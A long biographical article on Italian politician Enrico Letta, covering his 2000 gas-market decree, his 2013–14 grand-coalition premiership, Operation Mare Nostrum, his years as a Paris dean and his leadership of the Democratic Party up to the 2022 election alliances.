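# Enrico Letta: Italian prime minister, academic dean and author of the EU's 2024 single-market report

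## Early career and first ministerial posts, 1991–2013

Enrico Letta (born in Pisa in 1966) is an Italian politician and academic who was prime minister from April 2013 to February 2014 and later led the Democratic Party (PD), Italy's main centre-left party. He is now a dean at IE University in Madrid. Around 2000 he had to write the rules of the EU's single market into Italian law, at the expense of a powerful national company. In 2024 he wrote a report for the EU on the market's future, advising EU governments on how to extend it.

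The single market is the EU-wide area in which goods, services, people and capital may move under common rules. These movements are called the "four freedoms". Abolishing customs duties achieves only part of this. A foreign gas supplier may be legally free to sell in Italy but unable to do so if one Italian company owns the pipelines. So the EU also legislates, often through directives, which set a result and leave each member state to write its own law to achieve it. The European Council, in which the heads of state or government of the EU countries meet, sets the Union's direction but does not pass its laws.

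Letta's party, the PD, descends partly from Christian Democracy (DC), a Catholic centrist party that dominated Italian governments for almost fifty years after the war. The DC fell apart in the early 1990s when magistrates exposed the bribery system that Italians call Tangentopoli ("Bribesville"), and by 1994 it no longer existed. Some of its members joined Silvio Berlusconi, a media owner who had just entered politics on the right. Others formed the Italian People's Party (PPI), which allied with the left. The PPI later dissolved into a centrist party called The Daisy, which merged in 2007 with the Democrats of the Left, the main heirs of the Italian Communist Party, to create the PD. Letta followed this path from the DC to the PD. His uncle Gianni Letta, then a journalist, joined Berlusconi instead, as International Business Times' *Enrico Letta Profile* recounts, and the careers of uncle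 and nephew kept crossing afterwards.

### Andreatta's pupil

Letta spent his first years in Strasbourg, studied political science at the University of Pisa and took a doctorate at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, also in Pisa. IE University's *Enrico Letta* and Sky TG24's *Enrico Letta compie 60 anni, la carriera dell'ex premier* give the subject of the doctorate as European law. Letta's *Curriculum Vitae* (2013), issued while he was prime minister, gives it as international law and the date as 1997. CNN's *Enrico Letta Fast Facts* (2013) gives the date as 2007, which is probably a mistake because he was in the middle of a term in government then.

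Letta entered politics well before 1998, the date given in the European Commission's *Enrico Letta*. He sat on Pisa's city council from 1990 to 1994. From 1991 to 1995 he was president of the European Young Christian Democrats, the youth wing of the European People's Party, which brings together Europe's Christian democratic parties. In January 1997 he became deputy secretary of the PPI. The Commission also says he entered politics "after working as an academic", but the university teaching posts in his *Curriculum Vitae* begin only in 2001, after his first two ministries.

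Before 1998, Letta had a research job and a patron, Beniamino Andreatta, an economist on the left of the DC. Andreatta had founded the Agenzia di Ricerche e Legislazione (AREL), a Rome institute that studies policy and legislation. Letta joined it as a researcher in 1990 and was its secretary-general for twenty years from 1993 (he is now its president, according to AREL's *Enrico Letta*). When Andreatta became foreign minister in 1993, in the government of the former central banker Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, he made Letta his chief of staff. Letta was still in his twenties and, going by his own dates, had not yet finished his first degree.

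He next worked at the Treasury, where he was secretary-general of the Committee for the Euro in 1996–97, according to the World Economic Forum's *Enrico Letta*. Italy was then trying to qualify for the single currency, and it was far from certain to succeed. Letta argued for joining in a 1997 book whose title translates roughly as "Yes to the euro: dying for Maastricht", after the treaty that set the entry conditions.

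In October 1998 Massimo D'Alema, a former Communist, formed a government with PPI support and appointed Letta minister for Community policies. At 32 he was Italy's youngest minister since the war. The job carried little power of its own. Its holder coordinated Italy's dealings with the European Community and helped to get directives into Italian law, working through whichever ministry controlled the subject. In December 1999 Letta replaced Pier Luigi Bersani as minister of industry, commerce and crafts, with responsibility for energy. Giuliano Amato, who succeeded D'Alema in April 2000, kept him there and added foreign trade to his responsibilities. Letta stayed until the centre-left government left office in June 2001.

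### The gas decree of 2000

The measure named after him dates from his first months at the industry ministry. Eni, the national oil and gas company, then controlled nearly all of Italy's gas market. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Italy's gas sector poised for boom once deregulation hurdles cleared*, its subsidiary Agip operated 90% of domestic production, while another, Snam, brought in 91% of imports and owned 96% of the high- and low-pressure pipelines. Eni also held almost all the storage and 41% of the biggest retailer. The employers' association Confindustria put Italian gas prices 13% above the European average for households and 34% above it for industry.

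Directive 98/30/EC of June 1998 set common rules for the EU's internal market in natural gas. Italy implemented it through legislative decree 164 of 23 May 2000. The government drafts such decrees under a mandate from parliament. According to the preamble, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto Legislativo 23 maggio 2000, n. 164* (2000), the cabinet first approved the decree on 14 February, under D'Alema, and gave final approval on 19 May, under Amato. Letta was industry minister on both dates, and the industry minister proposed the decree with the prime minister and the minister for Community policies. The energy lawyers D'Ostuni, Bellia and D'Andrea call it the Letta decree and pair it with the Bersani decree of 1999, which had done the same for electricity.

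Article 1 made six activities free: importing, exporting, transporting, dispatching (controlling the flows through the network), locally distributing and selling gas. Extraction and storage stayed largely under the existing rules. However, a company importing gas from outside the EU still needed the ministry's authorisation and had to hold strategic stocks in Italy equal to 10% of its yearly imports. The ministry could refuse only on objective grounds, and if it had not refused within three months, the importer could go ahead.

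In local distribution, where each street has only one set of gas pipes, companies would instead compete for the right to run the network. Municipalities had to award the service by tender, for at most twelve years at a time. Existing concessions could continue for a transitional period of five years from the end of 2000, with extensions for operators that merged or were large enough.

Power stations and customers using more than 200,000 cubic metres a year immediately gained the right to choose their supplier. All other customers, including households, gained it on 1 January 2003.

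The decree obliged gas companies to let others use their networks, so that customers could be served by the supplier they chose. A company could refuse if it lacked capacity, unless the customer paid for the works needed to create it, or if access would interfere with a public-service obligation. It could also refuse if access would cause it serious financial difficulty because of "take-or-pay" contracts, under which an importer pays for a minimum volume of gas whether or not it takes delivery. Eni had long-term contracts of this kind and might end up paying for gas it could not sell if rivals won its customers. This third ground applied only to contracts that predated the directive, and the company needed a temporary exemption from the ministry, which had to notify the European Commission.

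The limits on Eni are in Articles 19 and 21. The caps in Article 19 apply to any gas company and do not mention Eni, but no other company was close to reaching them.

- From 2003 to 2010, no company could sell final customers more than 50% of national gas consumption.
- From 2002 to 2010, no company could feed into the national network, for sale in Italy, imported or Italian gas amounting to more than 75% of national consumption. This ceiling fell by two percentage points a year until it reached 61%.

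The second cap therefore reached its lowest level in 2009. (*Italy approves decisive gas deregulation bill* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000), written before the official text came out, gives the date as 2010, a year late.) Gas that a company burned itself did not count towards either limit, and the test was a three-year average, so exceeding a limit in one year would not by itself put a company in breach. The competition authority was to act against violations.

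Article 21 required a separate company to run gas transport and dispatching from January 2002. That company could also run storage, with separate accounts and management, but no other gas business. Distribution needed its own company. The separate companies could still have the same owner, and the article did not oblige Eni to sell Snam.

How hard was this on Eni? Letta insisted that it would do the company no harm in the long run, because the market was about to grow by a third in eight years. Oil & Gas Journal's *Italian gas decontrol*, on an earlier draft with a somewhat different cap, has the numbers needed to check this. Eni then had 85% of pipeline shipments and 88% of sales, in a country using 65.3 billion cubic metres a year, and it expected consumption to reach 88 billion by 2010. On that forecast, 61% of the 2010 market comes to about 54 billion cubic metres, against the 55 or 56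 billion that Eni was already shipping. So Letta was roughly right about the upstream business: Eni could give up a quarter of the market and still move almost as much gas. He was on weaker ground with sales to final customers, where a 50% cap implied a fall from about 57 billion cubic metres to 44 billion. (This ignores the gas Eni used itself, which would soften both caps.)

The same arithmetic may explain why some people doubted the reform would lower prices. Letta promised "a structural plummeting of tariffs" and a return to the European average. Snam's competitors thought the decree was balanced on the whole. But Andrea Lolli, chair of the association of municipal utilities, feared it would open up distribution and sales but barely touch production and imports, where the price of the gas itself is set. Most of that gas would stay with Snam under the take-or-pay contracts.

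Later events gave Lolli's view some support. ARERA, the Italian energy regulator, later reported that, to stay under the import ceilings, Eni sold other companies part of its contracted gas outside Italy, together with the right to use the cross-border pipelines that carried it. Eni's share of imports fell as the law required, but some of the new entrants now depended on Eni for the gas they sold in competition with it. Capobianco (2005), in *Italy*, reported that the competition and energy authorities still found the gas market insufficiently competitive and Eni dominant, and that the competition authority had opened an investigation into alleged abuse. In 2012, a prime ministerial decree took the step that the earlier decree had avoided and made Eni sell its entire stake in Snam, according to Snam's *Unbundling model*.

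On this evidence, the Letta decree was not a failure. It gave every Italian gas customer a legal right to switch suppliers and put the pipelines into a separate company, which presumably made the later sale easier. But it could not create a second large importer, and without one the right to switch was less useful than Letta had hoped.

### Brussels, Prodi and the deputy leadership

Letta won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies in 2001 and ran The Daisy's economic policy from 2002. In June 2004 he moved to the European Parliament, winning nearly 179,000 votes in north-eastern Italy, and joined the liberal group. He sat on the economic and monetary affairs committee, a temporary committee on the EU's finances for 2007–2013, and the delegation for relations with the Maghreb. The budget was the main dispute of the period. Agence Europe (2005) reported that the economic committee voted by a large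 majority that February to adopt Letta's opinion, which supported the Commission's proposed spending ceiling of 1.24% of GDP. He presented the vote as a rebuff to Eurosceptics.

Letta left the European Parliament partway through its 2004–2009 term, after again winning a seat in the Italian parliament. His CV dates his departure to April 2006, and the European Parliament's *Enrico Letta* also gives his membership as 2004–2006. The European Commission lists him as a member "from 2004-2009", which covers the whole term.

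The centre-left had narrowly won that spring's general election, and Romano Prodi, the new prime minister, made Letta his under-secretary. The post is more important than its title suggests, because the under-secretary to the prime minister is also secretary of the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet. He helps to prepare its business and sees nearly everything that passes through the government. Letta took over the post from his uncle Gianni, who had held it under Berlusconi, and became Prodi's closest adviser. Prodi's majority collapsed after the justice minister, Clemente Mastella, resigned, and Letta handed the post back to his uncle in May 2008.

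While he was in that job, the PD was formed and Letta ran to be its first leader. He announced his candidacy in a YouTube video in July 2007 and drew support mainly from former members of The Daisy, but he never had much chance. Walter Veltroni, the mayor of Rome, had done more than anyone to create the new party, and he won the open primary that October with 75.8% of the vote. Rosy Bindi, a former health minister, received 12.9% and Letta 11.0%.

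The defeat did little damage to his career. Veltroni gave him the labour and welfare brief, which he held in the shadow cabinet after the PD lost the 2008 election. In the 2009 leadership contest he backed the winner, Bersani, his predecessor as industry minister, and that November he became deputy secretary, the party's second-highest post. He used the position in part to talk to opponents. In June 2010 he invited leading figures of the Northern League, then Berlusconi's partner in government, to a three-day meeting he held in Verona, and won public praise from the League's leader, Umberto Bossi. The BBC's *Profile* describes him as a bridge-builder on the moderate side of the PD.

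The general election of February 2013 left no party or alliance with a majority in the Senate, and Bersani could not form a government. When parliament voted for a new president of the republic in April, two candidates backed by the PD, one of them Prodi, lost. Bersani and the rest of the party leadership, including Letta, resigned on 20 April. Letta became prime minister on 28 April.

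## Prime minister in a grand coalition, April 2013 to February 2014

An Italian government needs the confidence of both houses of parliament, and in February 2013 Italians elected the two houses under different rules. In the Chamber of Deputies, the alliance with the most votes nationwide received at least 340 of the 630 seats. Bersani's centre-left alliance beat Berlusconi's centre-right by 29.54% to 29.18%, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Parliamentary Elections lead to an ungovernable Italy*. Its lead of about 126,000 votes was enough to secure those seats. In the Senate, most regions had their own seat bonus for the leading alliance, so a win in one region could cancel out a loss in another. In Lombardy, the most populous region, Berlusconi's alliance took 27 seats and Bersani's 11. Nationally, the centre-left won only 123 of the 315 elected seats.

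The Senate result ruled out the coalition many observers had expected, between Bersani's PD and the centrists of Mario Monti, the outgoing prime minister, who had only 19 senators (D'Alimonte 2013, *The Italian Elections of February 2013*). The PD needed either the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, or Berlusconi's People of Freedom (PdL). Five Star rebuffed Bersani, and he would not govern with the PdL. Letta also opposed a grand coalition, a government of parties that normally oppose each other. Some weeks before he led one, he told the president that the "bitter conflicts" between the parties made it unsuitable, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano.

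Parliament re-elected President Giorgio Napolitano on 20 April because it could not agree on a successor. He threatened to resign if the parties failed again, and the threat was credible because he had not wanted a second term. The PD leadership gave way on 23 April. The next day Napolitano asked Letta to form a government, describing a broad agreement between the parties as the only prospect available (*Dichiarazione del Presidente della Repubblica Giorgio Napolitano in occasione del conferimento dell'incarico*, 2013).

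Giuliano Amato, in whose government Letta had served, had been the favourite until that morning. Virgo, in *Enrico Letta handed government mandate from Napolitano*, reports speculation that Napolitano feared a revolt by part of the PD against Amato, who was 74 and whom some associated with a discredited political class. Letta was 46 and had more support among the party's younger members. The PdL would have preferred Amato, but Blitz Quotidiano reported that it liked Letta too.

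Letta's uncle, Gianni Letta, had been Berlusconi's under-secretary in three governments and took part with him in the talks on the new one. Supporters of the coalition hoped this family connection would ease twenty years of hostility between the two camps. Others suspected that the uncle was there to protect Berlusconi's interests. A commentary from Casa Italiana NYU, an Italian cultural centre in New York, reports that suspicion and gives two reasons to doubt it. The first is that Gianni Letta was also Berlusconi's go-between with the Vatican, which may have mattered more in forming the government. The second is that Berlusconi wanted the economics ministry for himself or his ally Renato Brunetta, but Enrico Letta gave it to Fabrizio Saccomanni, who belonged to no party. The PdL got five ministries, and its secretary, Angelino Alfano, became deputy prime minister and interior minister.

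The government took office on 28 April. The Chamber approved it the next day by 453 votes to 153, with 17 abstentions, according to Blitz Quotidiano (some accounts give 152 votes against). The Senate followed on 30 April by 233 to 59, with 18 abstentions, according to Il Post's *Le foto di martedì al Senato* (2013). Letta told the senators that people expected far too much of his government. His programme had encouraged those expectations a little by promising relief from property tax, no rise in VAT, a minimum income for poor families and a new constitution for parliament. Blitz Quotidiano noted that he had not said how he would pay for it.

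### Jobs, party funding and the tax on homes

Italy had been in recession for almost two years, and about 40% of young people in its labour force were unemployed. In June Letta brought the economy and labour ministers of Germany, France and Spain to Rome to agree on a common approach before a summit in Brussels. After the summit he announced that Italy would receive €1.5 billion in EU funds against youth unemployment. The government exempted employers from social security contributions when they hired unemployed young people. A wider "action decree" paid for public works, reduced bureaucracy and subsidised loans for machinery. The opposition and others proposed 800 amendments, so Letta tied the decree to a confidence vote in the Chamber, which he won by 427 to 167, according to Ahram Online's *Italy govt wins confidence vote on growth package*.

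None of this had visibly reduced youth unemployment by the autumn. In October, Blitz Quotidiano reported that it stood at 40.1%, the highest since 1977, and that overall unemployment was 12.2%. It would be unfair to expect much so soon, since the Youth Guarantee, the EU scheme for offering young people work or training, was due to start in Italy only on 1 January 2014, seven weeks before Letta left office.

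Ending direct public funding for parties took Letta longer than he had promised. The cabinet approved a bill on 31 May and the Chamber passed an amended version, but it was still not law in December. Letta admitted to parliament that too many months had passed. The government then issued a decree-law, which takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament converts it into law within 60 days. Parliament did so on 21 February 2014, the day before he left office. The law phased out the direct payments by 2017 and let taxpayers assign 0.2% of their income tax to a party instead.

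On 29 August the cabinet abolished the property tax IMU on main homes and farm buildings. Monti's government had introduced the tax, and ending it was the PdL's main demand. From 2014, however, owners of main homes had to pay a new municipal charge, the TASI, which offset part of their savings.

The economy stopped shrinking during Letta's time in office but did not recover. In his speech of 11 December, published as *Comunicazioni del Presidente del Consiglio dei ministri sulla situazione politica generale* (2013), he reported that the third quarter was the first in more than two years without a fall in GDP. Output still fell by almost 2% over 2013 as a whole. He also told parliament that Italy and Germany were the only large European countries with a deficit below 3% of GDP, the EU's limit. Italy's deficit had been slightly over the limit in October, and official statistics put it at about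 3% for the year. He forecast growth of 1% in 2014 and 2% in 2015. Nearly all independent forecasters thought this optimistic, according to the broadcaster LBCI, and the economy barely grew in 2014.

### Lampedusa and Mare Nostrum

On 3 October 2013 a fishing boat from Misrata in Libya, carrying more than 500 people, had engine trouble within sight of the Italian island of Lampedusa. Someone lit a blanket to attract attention and the flames reached some petrol. The passengers crowded to the other side and the boat capsized. Rescuers saved 155 people, but more than 360 died. Eight days later another boat sank in the Maltese rescue zone, killing at least 34.

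On 12 October, without waiting for the other EU governments, Letta announced a "military-humanitarian mission" to begin within days. L'Unità (2013) remarked that its philosophy was the opposite of the earlier centre-right governments' policy of turning boats back. Operation Mare Nostrum started on 18 October. The navy kept an amphibious ship, one or two frigates and smaller patrol vessels in the waters between Sicily and Libya, and used aircraft and drones to find the boats. The crews had orders to rescue migrants and catch smugglers.

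In a year, the operation rescued at least 150,000 people, according to the most common estimate, though Letta himself has used a lower figure of 100,000. Alfano put the cost at about €114 million, which is roughly €760 per person rescued if the higher figure is right. The European Commission contributed €1.8 million, under 2% of the total, and Slovenia lent one patrol ship for six weeks.

Letta drew criticism from both sides. The anti-racism site Cronache di ordinario razzismo thought the government had put border control ahead of migrants' safety. The larger and more lasting objection came from the right. At the launch, the Catholic newspaper La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana predicted that rescuing people close to the Libyan coast would increase departures and enrich the smugglers. Eight years later, Gaiani (2021) repeated the charge in *Immigrazione, Letta sabota il suo stesso governo*, writing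 that Letta had turned the navy into a support force for traffickers.

Sea arrivals in Italy rose from about 43,000 in 2013 to 170,000 in 2014. In a 2018 interview with the French newspaper Libération, Letta responded to the argument that rescue attracted more migrants by saying that people kept coming after the operation ended. More than 150,000 did arrive in 2015. Given the wars in Syria and Libya, this is fairly good evidence that Mare Nostrum was not the main cause of the increase. It is not conclusive, because other ships were also rescuing people off Libya by then, and Mare Nostrum could have had a smaller effect on departures in 2014 that is hard to separate from the larger causes.

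Letta also told Libération that he had asked the other EU governments for help and that they had called it "an Italian problem". He was less bitter at the time, and after the European Council of October 2013 he called the outcome on migration "sufficient", Blitz Quotidiano reported. But the leaders had put off discussing asylum until the following June, by which time he was no longer prime minister.

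His successor's government ended Mare Nostrum on 31 October 2014. Morgese (2014) explains in *Le operazioni Mare Nostrum e Triton nel Mediterraneo centrale* that the government intended Triton, an operation by the EU border agency Frontex, to replace it. Triton had fewer ships, stayed nearer to Italy and concentrated on guarding the border. In April 2015 two shipwrecks killed more than 1,000 people within a week. Letta has called the end of Mare Nostrum a disaster. In *La "pazza idea" di un'altra Mare Nostrum* (2021), the sociologist and former senator Luigi Manconi proposed reviving it, arguing that Italy already had the ships and trained crews.

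### Berlusconi leaves, Alfano stays

The coalition had nearly collapsed a few days before the Lampedusa shipwreck. In the summer Italy's highest court had upheld Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud, and the length of the sentence meant the Senate would have to vote on expelling him. On 28 September he ordered the five PdL ministers to resign, saying it was because the cabinet had postponed a decree to stop VAT rising from 21% to 22%. EUobserver described the threat to the government as retaliation for his coming ban from the Senate. That explanation fits better, since withdrawing his ministers was a poor way to get the decree passed, and VAT went up a few days later.

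Letta went to see Napolitano, who made clear that he would dissolve parliament only if there was no alternative. PdL members who broke with Berlusconi could now expect to keep both their seats and their government, so dozens of them prepared to vote for Letta. On 2 October, with the Senate already debating, Berlusconi gave in and announced that his party would support the government, "not without internal disputes". Letta won by 235 to 70 in the Senate and 435 to 162 in the Chamber, according to DW's *Italian government survives* (2013), and the ministers stayed in office.

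The PdL split six weeks later, in mid-November, when Berlusconi dissolved it and revived Forza Italia, his party of the 1990s. Alfano refused to follow him and founded the New Centre-Right, taking the other four PdL ministers and enough members of parliament to keep Letta in office. Forza Italia went into opposition at the end of the month, and on 27 November the Senate expelled Berlusconi.

Letta asked for a new vote of confidence on 11 December and won it by 379 to 212 in the Chamber and 173 to 127 in the Senate, Blitz Quotidiano reported. He argued that the new majority was smaller but more united. But it was much more fragile, because 23 senators changing sides would have been enough to defeat him, whereas in October he could have survived more than 80 such defections.

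The split also ended the government's plan to speed up constitutional reform through a special procedure. The bill to create the procedure was one parliamentary vote away from final approval when Forza Italia withdrew its support, and Letta had to fall back on the ordinary procedure. He gave himself eighteen months to cut the number of members of parliament, abolish the provinces, end the Senate's power to bring down governments and redraw the division of powers between Rome and the regions. He also needed a new electoral law, since the Constitutional Court had just ruled against the one that produced the deadlock.

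### Renzi takes over

Three days before that vote, Matteo Renzi, the 38-year-old mayor of Florence, had won the PD leadership by a landslide. He had no post in the government and had made his name by promising to scrap the party's old guard. Rumours that he wanted Letta's job started at once. On 17 January 2014, during a television interview about the tension between them, Renzi posted the hashtag *#enricostaisereno*, "Enrico, don't worry". Italians still use *stai sereno* jokingly to mean a reassurance that comes before a betrayal.

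The next day Renzi reached an agreement with Berlusconi on a new electoral law, an overhaul of the Senate and a revision of regional powers. Both men leading institutional reform were now outside the government, and Berlusconi was in opposition to it. Letta replied with his own programme, a coalition pact centred on the economy. In February, after meeting Napolitano, he said he was sure it would convince all the governing parties, "even the PD", according to Blitz Quotidiano.

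It did not convince the PD. On 13 February Renzi asked the party leadership to declare a new government necessary and urgent, but said he did not want to put Letta on trial. The leadership agreed by 136 votes to 16, with two abstentions. Parliament had not withdrawn its confidence, but Letta could not govern against his own party, and he resigned the next day. On 17 February Napolitano asked Renzi to form a government, and Renzi took office on 22 February.

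Letta's critics said he had been too slow, and parts of his record support them. Almost a year after the election there was still no new electoral law, and the party-funding bill had spent half a year in parliament even though he had called it a priority. Letta had already argued in December that the "continual threat of instability" had weakened the government. This defence is convincing on constitutional reform, because Forza Italia's departure blocked the special procedure just before its final approval, but less so on party funding, where the Chamber had already approved a text.

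Renzi is a useful comparison because he inherited nearly the same majority, made up of the PD, Alfano's party and the centrists. O'Leary and Jones report in *Italy's Renzi wins final confidence vote, pledging reform* that he won his first confidence vote in the Chamber by 378 to 220, one vote fewer than Letta had received in December. Renzi also had two advantages that Letta had lacked, control of the PD and a deal with Berlusconi. Even so, his electoral law did not pass until May 2015, more than fourteen months after he took office, and voters rejected his Senate reform in a 2016 referendum. It seems unlikely that a faster prime minister could have finished either reform in Letta's 300 days in office with a partner who was trying to leave, though he could probably have settled party funding sooner.

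Letta remained a member of the Chamber until 2015, when he gave up his seat and went to teach in Paris.

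## Dean in Paris and leader of the Democratic Party, 2015–2023

On 19 April 2015, Letta announced on the talk show *Che tempo che fa* that he would give up his seat. He said he was resigning from "this Parliament" but not from politics or the PD, and that he would not draw a parliamentary pension. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Enrico Letta da Fabio Fazio mi dimetto da Parlamento non da politica*, he had told Sergio Mattarella, the new president of the republic, of his decision, but not his own party or Renzi.

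It is tempting to see the resignation as a protest against Renzi's electoral law, because Letta voted against it. But he made the announcement before the vote, and in the interview he was still hoping for a compromise. The law, which the Chamber passed in May, kept the 340-seat bonus but reserved it for a party that won 40% of the vote or, if none did, for the winner of a run-off. (The Constitutional Court struck down the run-off in 2017, before any election had used it.)

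The Chamber accepted his resignation in July by 287 votes to 82, in a secret ballot, after the PD's deputies gave him a standing ovation. His seat went to Beatrice Brignone, the next candidate on the PD's list in the Marche, who had already said she would leave the party and join the left-wing dissident Pippo Civati. This left Renzi with one vote fewer in the Chamber, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Enrico Letta si dimette standing ovation Camera* pointed out, but he still had a comfortable majority.

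Letta let his PD membership lapse that year, despite what he had said in April. He stayed out of party politics but still took part in public debate. In the 2016 referendum he supported Renzi's Senate reform, which was similar to one his own government had planned. He rejoined the PD in March 2019, when Nicola Zingaretti, the president of the Lazio region, won the leadership.

### The Paris School of International Affairs

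Sciences Po, a Paris university specialising in the social sciences, created the Paris School of International Affairs (PSIA) as a graduate school in 2010. The school teaches mainly in English, and about 70% of its students come from outside France. Under its first dean, the Lebanese political scientist Ghassan Salamé, enrolment grew from 500 to about 1,300 by 2014. When Letta became dean on 1 September 2015, the school was already large and international. It now has about 1,700 students.

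The clearest addition from his time is the Youth & Leaders Summit, an annual conference where politicians, diplomats and experts debate with the school's students. PSIA launched it in January 2016, four months after he arrived, according to International IDEA's *Youth and Leaders Summit*. He presumably had a large part in creating it, though some of the planning may have begun under Salamé.

The fourth summit, in January 2019, was about disruptive new technology and included a panel on governance and ethics in the digital age. Students ran some of the discussions that year, and Letta called them "the heart of this event" in Sciences Po's *YLS 2019 Program* (2019). The conference continued after he left, and Sharing4Good's *Youth & Leaders Summit 2026* announces the eleventh edition, on the choice of the next UN secretary-general.

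In June 2019 he also became president of the Association of Professional Schools of International Affairs (APSIA), a Washington-based body to which PSIA belongs. The European Commission says the term was two years. He left the deanship in 2021, when he returned to Italian politics. Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister, took over as dean in March 2022.

The move to Paris also gave him an argument he later used for the single market. In Strasbourg in the 1970s he had been simply a foreigner, but when he returned to France in 2015 he had the rights of an EU citizen. He described the difference to students in Washington as "a sense of freedom", according to Georgetown University's *Former Italian Prime Minister Enrico Letta Brings EU Expertise to the Hilltop*.

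### Institutes, a French committee and company boards

In 2016 Letta became president of the Jacques Delors Institute, a Paris think tank on European integration founded by Delors, the former European Commission president. That year he and the institute launched the Académie Notre Europe, a school on European issues. He remained the institute's president while he led the PD, which was unusual because the institute works on European policy and he was now a party politician with positions on it.

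He had already founded a school in Italy, the Scuola di Politiche, which offers courses for people aged 19 to 24. He announced the school and his resignation in the same television interview. The Italian plural "politiche" means "policies" as well as "politics".

In October 2017 Letta joined Comité Action Publique 2022, which the French government had set up, with President Emmanuel Macron's strong support, to propose reforms of the state and its administration. Frédéric Mion, the head of Sciences Po, was one of the committee's three chairs. The committee made 22 proposals in 2018, which a trade union published when the government did not. Letta also taught for short periods in Sydney and San Diego and sat on the advisory board of the UN's 2019 *Human Development Report*.

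He took up his company posts in the same years. In 2015 he had said that he wanted to earn his living from his work, as he had for some years from politics, and several businesses were interested in a former prime minister.

- Abertis, a Spanish motorway operator, appointed him to its board of directors in 2016.
- Amundi, a French asset manager, put him on its global advisory board in 2016.
- Eurasia Group, an American consultancy on political risk, made him a senior adviser in 2016.
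- Publicis, a French advertising group, put him on its international advisory board in 2019.
- Tikehau Capital, a French investment firm, also gave him a seat on its international advisory board.

The Abertis post was the weightiest, because directors share legal responsibility for a company's decisions and advisers generally do not.

### The PD calls him back

Renzi again played a part in Letta's return. He had left the PD in September 2019 to found Italia Viva, a small liberal party, but stayed in the coalition that the PD had just formed with the Five Star Movement under Giuseppe Conte. In January 2021 he pulled out, and Conte's government fell. In February Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, formed a national unity government. Every large party joined except Brothers of Italy, the right-wing party led by Giorgia Meloni.

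Zingaretti had defended Conte to the end, and the PD's internal minority blamed him for the outcome. He resigned on 4 March, saying he was ashamed of the power struggles in the party. Within days, Zingaretti, former prime minister Paolo Gentiloni, minister Dario Franceschini and Emilia-Romagna president Stefano Bonaccini asked Letta to take over. Letta asked for a few days to think and accepted on 12 March. Two days later the party's national assembly elected him by 860 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

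The PD probably chose Letta because he had been away for six years, so no faction had to accept a rival's victory. He also had experience of governing with the right, which the party was now doing again. But the near-unanimous vote gave little indication of his support among ordinary voters, because the party had not held a primary like the one Zingaretti won in 2019.

He began with the party's leadership, where men held most of the senior posts. He named a man and a woman, Peppe Provenzano and Irene Tinagli, as his deputy leaders and appointed an executive of eight men and eight women. Then he pushed the PD's two leaders in parliament, Graziano Delrio and Andrea Marcucci, to step down in favour of women. By the end of March, Simona Malpezzi led the party's senators and Debora Serracchiani led its members in the Chamber of Deputies.

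In May 2021 Letta made his best-known policy proposal, a €10,000 grant for about half of Italy's 18-year-olds, chosen by family means, to spend on education, housing or starting work. It would go to some 280,000 people a year and cost €2.8 billion annually. Letta proposed to fund it by raising inheritance tax to as much as 20% on estates above €5 million. Spouses and children in Italy pay 4%, and only on what each inherits above €1 million. Draghi rejected the idea at once, saying that this was a time to give people money, not take it from them. The proposal went no further in that government, but Letta put it in the PD's 2022 election programme.

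He also failed to get the Zan bill passed, which would have extended hate-crime law to cover sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. The League and Forza Italia wanted changes, but Letta held out for the text that the Chamber had already passed. In October 2021 the Senate stopped the bill by 154 votes to 131 in a secret ballot. It is hard to know whether a compromise would have passed, but his approach secured none of the protections in the bill.

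Elections went better for him that autumn. He ran for the Chamber in Siena, where the former economy minister Pier Carlo Padoan had given up his seat, and won on 4 October with 49.9% against 37.8% for the centre-right candidate. In the local elections that month the PD and its allies won Milan, Bologna, Naples, Rome and Turin. These results were a limited guide to national alliances, because the PD and Five Star backed the same candidate in Naples and Bologna but competed in Rome and Turin, where the PD took the city halls from Five Star.

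In January 2022 parliament had to elect a president. Letta said he favoured Draghi and Mattarella, although Mattarella had ruled out a second term. The other candidacies failed one by one, while more and more members voted for Mattarella without instruction from their leaders. On 29 January Letta urged the parties to follow "the Parliament's wisdom". They asked Mattarella to stay, and he won with 759 votes. The result kept Draghi in office as prime minister, which suited the PD, the party most comfortable with his government.

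### How the alliances failed

That government lasted six more months. Five Star had grown critical of sending arms to Ukraine and of Draghi's economic and environmental policies, and on 14 July it refused to support an aid package for households and businesses. Draghi offered to resign, but Mattarella sent him back to parliament. On 20 July only 95 senators backed him in a confidence vote, the lowest number of that parliament. Five Star did not take part, and the League and Forza Italia walked out, as La Voce di New York's *La Camera applaude Draghi ma lui lascia* (2022) reports. Draghi resigned the next day, and Mattarella called an election for 25 September.

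The 2017 electoral law put parties that ran alone at a disadvantage. Of the 400 seats in the new, smaller Chamber, 147 belonged to single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes won. Nearly all the others were proportional. Parties in a coalition shared one candidate in each constituency but kept separate lists for the proportional seats. Voters could not split their vote between one party's list and another coalition's candidate. Three parties with 15% each, running separately, would probably lose a constituency to a coalition with 40%, but could win it if they agreed on a candidate. The Senate worked in much the same way.

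Meloni had opposed Draghi from the start, while the League and Forza Italia had sat in his cabinet. By 28 July, the three parties and their smaller allies had nevertheless agreed how to divide the 221 constituencies of the two houses. Brothers of Italy would contest 98, the League 70, Forza Italia and a small ally 42, and two minor groups 11.

Letta had spent more than a year preparing an alliance with Five Star. He now ruled it out, calling the break "irreversible", because Conte had started the crisis that brought down Draghi's government. Conte called Letta arrogant and hypocritical and ran alone, to the left of the PD. He campaigned for a minimum wage and defended the citizens' income, a benefit for poor households that Five Star had introduced.

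Letta then turned to the centre for allies. On 2 August he signed a pact with the small pro-European party More Europe and with Carlo Calenda, a former industry minister whose liberal party, Action, supported nuclear power. Four days later he signed another with the Greens and Left Alliance and with Civic Commitment, a group of former Five Star members. Calenda withdrew the next day, saying he could not run alongside the Greens and Left, who opposed nuclear power and had voted against Draghi. More Europe stayed with Letta, while Calenda formed a joint list with Renzi.

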